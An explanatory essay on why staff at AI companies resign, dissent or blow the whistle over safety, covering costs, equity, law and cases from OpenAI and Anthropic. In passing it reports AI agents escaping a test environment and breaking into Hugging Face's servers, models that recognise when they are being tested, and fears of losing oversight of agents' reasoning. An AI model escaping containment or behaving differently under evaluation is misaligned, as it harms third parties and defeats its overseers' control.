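# Why people inside AI companies take costly safety actions

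## The actions, the people and the basic puzzle

Some employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies oppose their employer over safety by arguing with managers, refusing work, signing open letters or resigning. This is costly dissent, which means opposing an employer's decision in a way that risks pay, company shares, position, reputation or relationships. Safety-driven restraint means holding back from work, a training run or a release because of the harm it might do. It includes executives' decisions to order a pause, which is a deliberate halt or delay in training, testing or releasing AI models. In both cases, the person gives up something definite for a result that may never come.

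### The companies and their staff

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Most known cases of dissent come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research lab with the mission of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. The company defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable work humans now do (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start their company in 2021. Anthropic has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading firms (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

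Capabilities staff make the models better at coding, mathematics and long tasks. Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to keep future systems under human control. The safety group can be small. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that, by his count, about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained that August. The two kinds of work also overlap. AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective methods for stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. A safety researcher can therefore help make a current product fit for sale while worrying about future models.

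Many safety staff fear that AI development is heading towards catastrophe. Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reports the argument made by Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind and announced his resignation in September 2026. He argued that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people in virtually every domain, but researchers have only a "rudimentary" understanding of how to give such systems goals that match what people want, a problem called alignment. He said that capabilities are improving much faster than alignment research, and that a system with the wrong goals and superior abilities could escape human control and disempower or kill humanity. Chughtai did not think this inevitable, and he called for companies to coordinate and slow the race to build such systems.

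Other prominent researchers reject the argument. In 2024 Goldman listed Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought that the fear was overhyped, that AGI was decades away and that the alarm would probably lead to laws that stifle innovation. The companies' own staff also disagree with one another. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and most seemed content under the new regime the following year, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The dissenters are a minority, and explaining their actions requires knowing what they believe, whether or not they are right.

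### What an objector can do

A private objection requires the least personal sacrifice. A researcher who tells her manager that a model needs another month of testing loses some goodwill. Refusing a task requires a greater sacrifice, because a colleague has to do the work and the manager may remember the refusal when deciding promotions. Refusals can stay between two people, which makes them hard for outsiders to count.

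Employees who sign an open letter attach their names to an objection, but they share the exposure with the other signers. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer found that the public charges lacked detail and noted that the agreements might be the reason. An employee who criticizes the company alone and by name is more exposed. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the AI race, two people still employed there publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treated their agreement as what distinguished this resignation from similar ones.

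Employees who go to a regulator or the press may share confidential material, which puts them at risk of being fired or sued. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its team on controlling superhuman AI, for leaking information.

People who resign give up the job itself. Jan Leike, who co-led Aschenbrenner's team, left OpenAI the next month and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in the *New York Times*.

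This ranking of actions by how much people stand to lose is rough. A well-known researcher with savings and three job offers may lose less by resigning than a junior colleague loses by criticising the company under her own name. An employee who is fired for leaking also loses what she would have lost by resigning, and the company chooses when she leaves.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. People who think an organisation is going wrong can leave it, which he called exit, or object from within, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members slow to leave and gives them a reason to try to fix the organisation first.

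Voice conveys more information than exit. Lowenstein (2025) gives the example of a restaurant customer who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. The complaint is clear, whereas a customer who stops coming could have left for any number of reasons. Exit also rules out using voice later, while a customer who complains can still leave.

Resignations from AI companies blur the distinction, since a person can leave and explain why at the same time. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" but, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, did not specify why he was leaving. Hitzig was more specific. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she thought could give OpenAI an incentive to shape the behaviour of users who had confided their medical fears and relationship troubles. A manager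 at OpenAI could have acted on her essay, while one at Anthropic with only Sharma's public letter would have had to guess what he wanted changed. By leaving, both gave up the chance to argue their case in internal meetings.

A threat to leave is also a form of voice, and it can be strong when nearly everyone joins in. When OpenAI's staff revolted over Altman's firing in November 2023, he was back within five days. That revolt was not a safety action, however, and the employees had shares worth millions whose value depended on the company's commercial prospects.

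In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) argued that some complaints are more likely than others to lead to voice, or protest. Customers switch brands if a company's food starts to taste worse, but some of them protest if it becomes a health hazard. Similarly, drivers abandon an ugly car but campaign about an unsafe one. He attributed this to the public interest at stake, which can make protest feel worthwhile in itself to "some people at some time". His examples concern customers and shareholders, who do not depend on the firm for a salary, so his argument may not apply in the same way to employees.

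### The puzzle

Suppose a researcher resigns and her company delays a dangerous release as a result. Everyone the model might have harmed benefits from the delay, including colleagues who stayed silent and kept their shares, but only she loses her job. The delay is what economists call a public good, a benefit people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, so each person has a reason to let someone else act. Hirschman observed that people who seem apathetic about an issue often care about it considerably but hope someone else will make the effort.

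One person's act may also make no difference, because the company may still release the model on schedule or may have been about to delay it anyway. Even afterwards, the effect of a single act is hard to isolate. For example, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in September 2026 that followed one researcher's resignation and grew when company chief executives called for a slowdown.

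Political scientists know a milder version of this problem as the paradox of voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* traces to the economist Anthony Downs in 1957. The expected benefits of voting seem too small to justify the time and effort, so it is surprising that anyone votes. The puzzle is deeper at AI companies because voting takes about an hour, while resigning may cost an employee a fortune. But one member of a safety team of 30 could have far more influence than one voter in an electorate of 100 million.

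### A rule for the decision

Downs's reasoning fits in one line: R = PB − C. The reward R from voting equals the probability P that the vote decides the election, times the benefit B of having one's candidate win, minus the cost C of voting. With P close to zero, almost any cost makes R negative. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term:

R = PB − C + D

D stood for the citizen's sense of duty and other satisfactions that come from voting itself, whoever wins. According to Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, graduate students' notes on the paper, D also included the wish to affirm one's party allegiance or sense of having a say.

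Those satisfactions are of different kinds, and for costly dissent it helps to separate them. Splitting D into an expressive part, E, and an identity part, I, gives a rule under which a person acts when

pB + E + I > C

Riker and Ordeshook did not make this split. The terms have the following meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| p, pivotality | The probability that this one person's act changes the outcome | On a parents' committee of nine, one parent's vote decides the matter only if the other eight split four to four |
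| B, value of the changed outcome | How much the actor cares about the difference, for herself and for anyone else she takes into account | What a resident would give up to have a pedestrian crossing outside the school |
| E, expressive value | What it is worth to the actor to say or stand for something, even if nothing changes | A football fan cheers at the television, though the players cannot hear |
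| I, identity value | What it is worth to the actor to be, or remain, a certain kind of person or group member | A vegetarian, alone, leaves a wrongly delivered ham sandwich uneaten, though it will go in the bin |
| C, private cost | What the actor herself gives up | A witness loses a day's wages to testify in court |

The size of B depends heavily on whose benefit the actor counts. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $500,000 by resigning and thinks her resignation has one chance in 1,000 of delaying a risky release. If she counts only the benefit to her family, which she values at $1 million, pB is $1,000, and E and I must add up to at least $499,000 to justify resigning. If she believes the delay is worth an average of one dollar to each of eight billion people, and she cares about them all equally, B is $8 billion and pB is $8 million. She should then resign even if E and I are zero, and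 she would break even at a probability of one in 16,000.

The philosopher Zach Barnett has defended voting along these lines. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he argues that voting can be rational for someone who cares about the social good when the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least 1/N, where N is the number of citizens. At a probability of 1/N, the expected benefit to society equals the average citizen's benefit from the better result. To reach that probability, Barnett assumes a reasonably close election, in which the expected loser has at least a 10% chance of winning. Nobody has comparable odds for a resignation, so the researcher's one in 1,000 is a guess, and if the researcher is wrong that a delay would help, pB could be negative.

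### Three kinds of reason

An instrumental reason, which corresponds to pB, rests on what the act is expected to bring about. The effect can be partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a voter can aim to enlarge the winner's mandate as well as to pick the winner, and an employee who has no hope of stopping a release can still hope for one more week of testing. An expressive reason, E, rests on what the act expresses or stands for, whether or not it changes anything. An identity-based reason, I, rests on being or remaining a certain kind of person or group member. Expressive and identity-based reasons often go together, but a person can have an identity-based reason to do something that nobody else will hear about.

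A manager might ask an evaluator to sign a safety report that leaves out a failed test. Company rules require her signature before release, so refusing would probably hold the model back until somebody runs the test again. By refusing, she would also tell her colleagues that the report is false. And she thinks of herself as someone who does not sign false reports. These are three different kinds of reason to refuse, and an observer who sees only her refusal cannot tell which of them led to it.

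Suppose a safety researcher comes to think that her company should not be building its next model at all. She attends the meetings where managers set the release conditions, and she believes she does more good there than she could anywhere else, provided she criticises the company only internally. She therefore has instrumental reasons to stay and keep quiet in public. She also has expressive reasons to sign an open letter her colleagues are circulating, because it states exactly what she thinks, even though she expects management to ignore it and drop her from the meetings. Finally, she has identity-based reasons to leave, quietly if need be, because she cannot reconcile the work with the person she takes herself to be. A colleague who sees the facts differently might have instrumental reasons to resign and, out of loyalty to the team, identity-based reasons to stay.

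Real statements are seldom easy to classify. Sharma wrote that, time and again, he had watched people at Anthropic, himself included, struggle to act on their values. That sounds like an identity-based reason, but someone hoping to shame his employer into better conduct could have written the same sentence.

The rule is a simplification. It compares one act with doing nothing, when an employee usually has half a dozen options. It also treats the terms as independent, but a high cost can raise p because outsiders are more likely to believe a warning from someone who gave up a fortune to give it. A cost can even become a benefit. After the American campus protests of 1970, Hirschman noticed that people who normally avoid the effort of protest sometimes come to value that effort for its own sake. And some people do not weigh identity against money. Once they conclude "I will not do this", they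 stop considering the alternatives, so assigning I a very large number misdescribes how they think.

Critics of the 1968 paper raised a more basic objection, that the theory can explain anything if a theorist may add a private satisfaction whenever the calculation fails to explain an act. Ordeshook (2006), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, answered that nobody calls it a tautology to say that people enter restaurants because they are hungry. The reply is partly fair, but we can check hunger separately from the restaurant visit, and E and I need the same kind of independent check. One clue is whether people respond to their chances of success. Voters who desert a small party for a larger one with a chance of winning evidently care about the result, as Wikisum notes. In August 2024, a week before the expected final vote on a California AI safety bill, Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI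 employee, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor to dispute OpenAI's objections to it. The timing suggests that they wanted to affect the vote, though they might well have picked the same week if they simply wanted to put their disagreement on record.

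## What a safety action costs, and what contracts and law change

Outsiders can measure C, the private cost in the rule pB + E + I > C, more closely than the other terms because much of it consists of company shares, which have a price and a vesting schedule. An employee who objects may also be dismissed or sued, lose her say in internal decisions and fall out with friends, which are losses without a market price. Two people with identical views about AI risk can lose very different amounts by acting on them, depending on what they signed, when they joined and where they live.

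### Shares and the timing of a resignation

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. A new employee is promised a certain number of shares, called a grant, but gets none of them if she leaves before the first vesting date. On that date a batch becomes hers, and smaller batches follow every month or quarter until she owns the whole grant, commonly after four years. If she leaves partway through, she normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

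An employee of a private company may own shares for years before she can sell them. The shares don't trade on a public market, so employees usually wait for a stock market listing or for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some of their shares.

Suppose a researcher joins a private AI company with a grant of 48,000 shares (all figures here are invented). The first 6,000 vest after six months, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. Investors have paid $50 a share, but she cannot sell hers yet, so she values each one at $30 in case the price falls before she can. In month 18 the company lets staff sell at $50, and she sells all her vested shares.

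| When she thinks of leaving | Next batch she would miss | Value of that batch to her | Vested shares she has not sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before the six-month date | 6,000 shares, for one more day's work | $180,000 | None |
| The day after it | 1,000 shares, for about another month's work | $30,000 | 6,000, worth $180,000 to her |
| Month 18, after selling | 1,000 shares, for another month's work | $50,000 | None, but she has $900,000 in cash before tax |

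The total she forfeits by leaving drops from $1.44 million in the first row to $1.26 million in the second. The $180,000 difference is pay for six months she has already worked, which she loses if she resigns the day before a vesting date instead of just after it. The remaining $1.26 million overstates her loss, since she would have to work another three and a half years for it and could earn money elsewhere in that time. California courts do not enforce contract terms that bar staff from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco who moves to a rival may lose very little. If she leaves the industry because she objects to what it is building, she loses most of the $1.26 million.

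The right to sell gives her more reason to stay, because she can now sell the shares she receives each month for $50,000. But it also makes resigning or criticising her employer easier, because she has $900,000 in the bank that she can live on and that her employer cannot take away.

Anthropic's employees went through a change of this kind in 2026. In February the company opened a tender offer that let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, their first chance to do so, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, and the stock closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

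Most employees could not sell all their shares at once. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders accepted a lock-up, which bans selling for up to 180 days. Employees other than the founders could still sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An employee with 10,000 vested shares could therefore sell 1,000 immediately but might have to wait until mid-May 2027 to sell the rest. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50, fell below the offer price on 24 November and closed at $91.88 on 27 November. The value of 10,000 shares fell from $1.115 million to about $919,000 in those eight days. A lock-up applies whether or not the holder still works at the company, so by itself it is no reason to stay in the job.

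Pledges to charity change who bears the loss. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half the staff are in a scheme that matches their donations with extra company shares, according to Infobae. If the researcher in the example had pledged 80% of her first batch, resigning a day early would cost her $36,000 and her chosen charities $144,000. She would lose less herself, but if she thinks the charities would use the money well, she has another reason to wait a day.

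### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Before mid-2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose all of their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or signed it and then broke its terms. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which banned them from criticising the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. The journalist Kelsey Piper described these terms in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

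Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April 2024. TIME reported that June that he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it created AGI, and that he had refused to sign away his ability to criticise it, though he believed refusing would forfeit millions. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo wrote online that he found it hard to value. He did not yet know what criticism he would want to make, the prospect of media attention scared him a little, and he was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He still could not speak freely, because he remained under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

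Kokotajlo gave up his future pay and any unvested shares when he resigned. When he refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI later, he also risked losing shares he had already earned. A colleague who shared his worries but meant to leave quietly had little reason to take that risk.

The terms became public in May 2024, when Vox published Piper's reporting. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Within days, Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. OpenAI abandoned the policy. According to an online copy of the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he had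 kept his vested equity.

If that is right, Kokotajlo ultimately lost none of the $2 million. His refusal was still costly in terms of C, which depends on what he expected to lose when he decided. If he had put the chance of losing the equity at 50%, his expected loss would have been $1 million. The risk was worse than that average suggests for a family with most of its wealth in one asset.

OpenAI's reversal did not reassure everyone. William Saunders, who had worked on the team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in February 2024 and signed the agreement to keep his right to sell. OpenAI later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he still told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview. His fear was reasonable, because a private company has considerable control over when shareholders can sell their shares. Storyboard18's *OpenAI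 employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes staff waiting a year and a half for permission to donate vested shares. The article does not connect the delay with dissent, but the delay shows how much an employee's wealth can depend on the company's timetable.

### Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon's financial sacrifice came from the vesting schedule. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he changed companies because Anthropic had the better reputation for safety. A week before he resigned in September 2026, he moved from training models to researching how to make them safer, but he still had a "feeling of impending doom".

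In a long post on X, he explained that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted by Nolan) because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that a company under pressure to race might later skip steps in overseeing its models, which had already learned to recognise when someone was testing them.

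Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that its shares begin to vest after six. On that schedule, he would have received his first batch in early November, about two weeks before the listing. Outsiders don't know the size of his grant, so they cannot say how much he gave up. He has said that the money barely affected his decision, but he did think that giving it up helped his credibility. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. His reasoning relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act that others believe because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it.

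But he still held shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event on 9 November, a professor asked him why he had not given them up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." He also said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he pledged the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name, according to an AFP interview in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He has not disclosed how many shares he owns. OpenAI was still private in November, with a listing planned for 2027, so he may not be able to sell all of them for some time.

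In September he gave up shares he did not yet own, but in November he had to decide whether to give up shares he had already earned, possibly worth a great deal, at a company he no longer worked for. His hesitation is evidence that he was not indifferent to money, but it does not show that his September warning was insincere. Because he made the pledge after public ridicule, it is weaker evidence of his private motives than it would have been in September.

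### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company's first explanation, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), was that an internal investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The dispute is largely about their dealings with outside safety groups. In July OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact at the company. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard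 had then taken his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). In a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let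 outside safety monitors into the company, and said former colleagues had been less willing to disagree openly since the firings.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had uncovered a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They declined to go into details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

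Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the investigation's findings. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, or OpenAI may have used such a rule to remove people it found troublesome. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would not have enforced against someone less critical of the company.

The uncertainty is also costly for the colleagues who remain. Suppose an employee with $2 million in unvested shares thinks that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator carries a 5% risk of dismissal. Counting the shares alone, her expected loss from one such conversation is $100,000. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, she faces that expected loss unless she can tell what the company would dismiss her for saying. OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes may reassure her somewhat, if she believes it.

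### Access, reputation and friends

A critic who keeps her job can still lose influence. Managers may stop inviting her to early discussions, and colleagues may stop showing her unfinished work. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, criticized the open letter about confidentiality that current and former employees published in June 2024. In a post that TIME quoted, he argued that safety work at OpenAI depended on people trusting one another to keep confidences, and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". By his argument, colleagues have a reason to be wary of a public critic even if they share her fears.

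Sixteen months later, Achiam himself criticized OpenAI publicly, after Encode, a nonprofit with three staff that had worked on California's AI safety law, accused the company of intimidating it. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X in a personal capacity that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk (Fortune, 2025). The criticism was mild, and he was a senior employee who had defended the company before, yet he still saw a possible risk to his career. This suggests how risky public criticism can look to people inside the company, though we don't know whether OpenAI would have punished him.

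The people whose respect an employee risks losing also tend to know one another. Many work or socialise in circles connected to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, according to Transformer. A safety researcher's colleagues may therefore also be her friends, her future referees and the people who advise funders on whether to support her next project. If she leaves over safety, some may admire her, while others may take it as criticism of their own decision to stay. There is little systematic evidence about how often leaving damages friendships.

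Publicity can be tiring too. Two months after resigning, Coxon occasionally stared into space during an interview with AFP, though he said he felt "fine" and that the state of the world frightened him more than the turbulence in his own life.

Insiders who speak anonymously avoid much of this while they stay anonymous. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. One concerned OpenAI's search for leakers. The company's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that was leaked to the press.

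### What employees asked companies to promise

The June 2024 letter, "A Right to Warn", sought to reduce these losses through voluntary commitments from AI companies. Its 13 signatories, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, support a culture of open criticism, and create a process for employees to take concerns to board members, regulators and independent watchdogs. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after trying those channels without success.

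The requests covered concerns about risk, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Kokotajlo told TIME that this mattered because much of what he considered dangerous was legal. Whistleblower law in regulated industries such as finance protects people who report violations, but AI companies had few rules to violate.

A company's promise can cover lawful conduct, but it protects employees only as far as they can enforce it. OpenAI now says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, which is close to what the letter asked for. The October dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such a promise when only the company knows what its investigation found.

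### What the law protects

An employee who discloses confidential material can face a lawsuit for breach of contract or for revealing trade secrets. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts Christopher Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who have risked such liability. Wylie told the press how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Since 2016, US federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist or reporting something dangerous but legal.

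California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act, or from using a contract to silence them. It also protects these employees if they report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

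The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief but does not have to prove she is right. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon might not have been covered until his final week at Anthropic, because he worked on pretraining until then. The act also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. It does not cover a post on X or a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. The warnings that Korbak says he gave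 inside OpenAI could in principle qualify if they concerned the kind of danger the act defines or a breach of the act.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It applies to contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report either internally or straight to the authorities. They may go public if their report brings no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces imminent danger. A breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. But the directive operates through member states' national laws, so it offers far more to an engineer in Paris than to one in San Francisco.

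The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply across the US. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make staff waive these rights. In its review of cases up to February 2026, AIWI still described the act as proposed. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

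Anthropic's listing made the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 more relevant to its staff. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who reasonably believes that her company has deceived investors about its safety testing can report that as possible fraud, even if no AI law requires the tests.

### Dissent about lawful conduct

Most of the complaints described so far fit these laws poorly. Jan Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, Zoë Hitzig to advertising in ChatGPT, and Coxon to the AI race, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in it. Kokotajlo resigned because he did not trust OpenAI with a technology it had not yet built. A company can give cause for all of these complaints without breaking a law, and a general fear of where the race is heading may not count as a "specific" danger.

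Suppose a researcher wants another month to test a model, as in the example of a private objection. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework requires the tests and her manager skips them, she can report a breach. If it doesn't, her manager has broken no rule by refusing the extra month. The company can then probably dismiss her for pressing the point, unless she has reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a catastrophic danger as the act defines it. Most US employment is at will, meaning that an employer may end it for any reason the law does not forbid, though US labour law gives some protection to employees who act together over their working conditions.

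Legislators have reasons to protect only some disclosures about risk. Protecting all of them would make it harder for companies to keep dangerous technical details secret and to remove an employee who had mishandled them. But under a narrow law, an employee has to judge before she speaks whether her worry meets a legal definition, often without being able to show the evidence to anyone outside the company.

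Winning a legal case may not restore what an employee has lost. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI lists him as still unemployed.

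## Acting to change the outcome, and whether to stay or leave

In the instrumental term, pB, p is the probability of the better outcome if the employee acts, minus its probability if she does nothing.

One person has more influence over a close decision than over a lopsided one. Suppose a researcher is one of nine people voting on a release. If each of the other eight is equally likely to vote either way, they tie and leave the decision to her 27% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of voting for release, they tie less than 5% of the time. Most researchers have no vote and must work through someone who does. If a researcher without a vote has a one in ten chance of changing one manager's vote from yes to no, her chance of changing the outcome in the evenly balanced case is about 2.7%.

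### How one employee can matter

An employee can try to persuade the people who make the decisions. In a 2025 online discussion about whether AI company staff should publicly call for a ban on superintelligence, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind defended working from inside. The researcher expected blunt public statements either to go unnoticed or to annoy the colleagues whose cooperation safety work needs, and thought it more promising to write an internal memo or post frightening examples of current AI behaviour in a busy company channel. Successful internal persuasion rarely becomes public, so outsiders hear more about the objections that failed.

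Employees can also withhold scarce skills. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a company would rather negotiate than lose a dozen good AI researchers, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and they are "nearly irreplaceable". He warns that this leverage may not last, since AI systems able to do AI research could start making these researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

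People with scarce skills can influence AI companies before they are hired. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to tell the firms they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other firms almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of what recruits care about. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, similarly thinks that pressure from staff who object loudly or quit has worked partly because companies fear their employees will decide they work for "the bad guys".

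A third possibility is to tell outsiders something they could not otherwise know. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned around the time of the October 2026 dismissals. According to Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction but thought OpenAI's safety culture was inadequate even for more ordinary dangers. Few outsiders could have judged that as well as he could, because he had led the work on the reports.

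An insider's warning can also matter because of who gives it. In the 2025 discussion, a participant who favoured a halt said elected officials had noticed that the companies talked about risk but did not ask governments to stop everyone, themselves included. The participant thought that even researchers of modest rank could help by calling for a halt whenever they spoke in public. The Google DeepMind researcher doubted this, arguing that famous scientists had already called the situation dangerous, that many lab staff sincerely disagreed with them, and that a few more names would leave policymakers with the same conflicting opinions.

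The two came closer to agreeing about the effect an employee can have on colleagues. The advocate of a halt thought that 12 respected people in one company could make others there feel able to voice a wider range of opinions, and the researcher agreed that this was worth attempting, though extremely hard. One person's contribution to such an effort can be larger than it looks. Suppose managers will give way once enough people object, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 50. Each of the first 50 objectors then has a 2% chance of being the one who changes the decision.

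### Who would fill the job

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do an employee's work if she did not. To judge how much difference she makes, an employee should compare her results with what her replacement would achieve. If a safety researcher finds ten serious flaws a year and her replacement would find nine, the company finds one more flaw a year because she is there.

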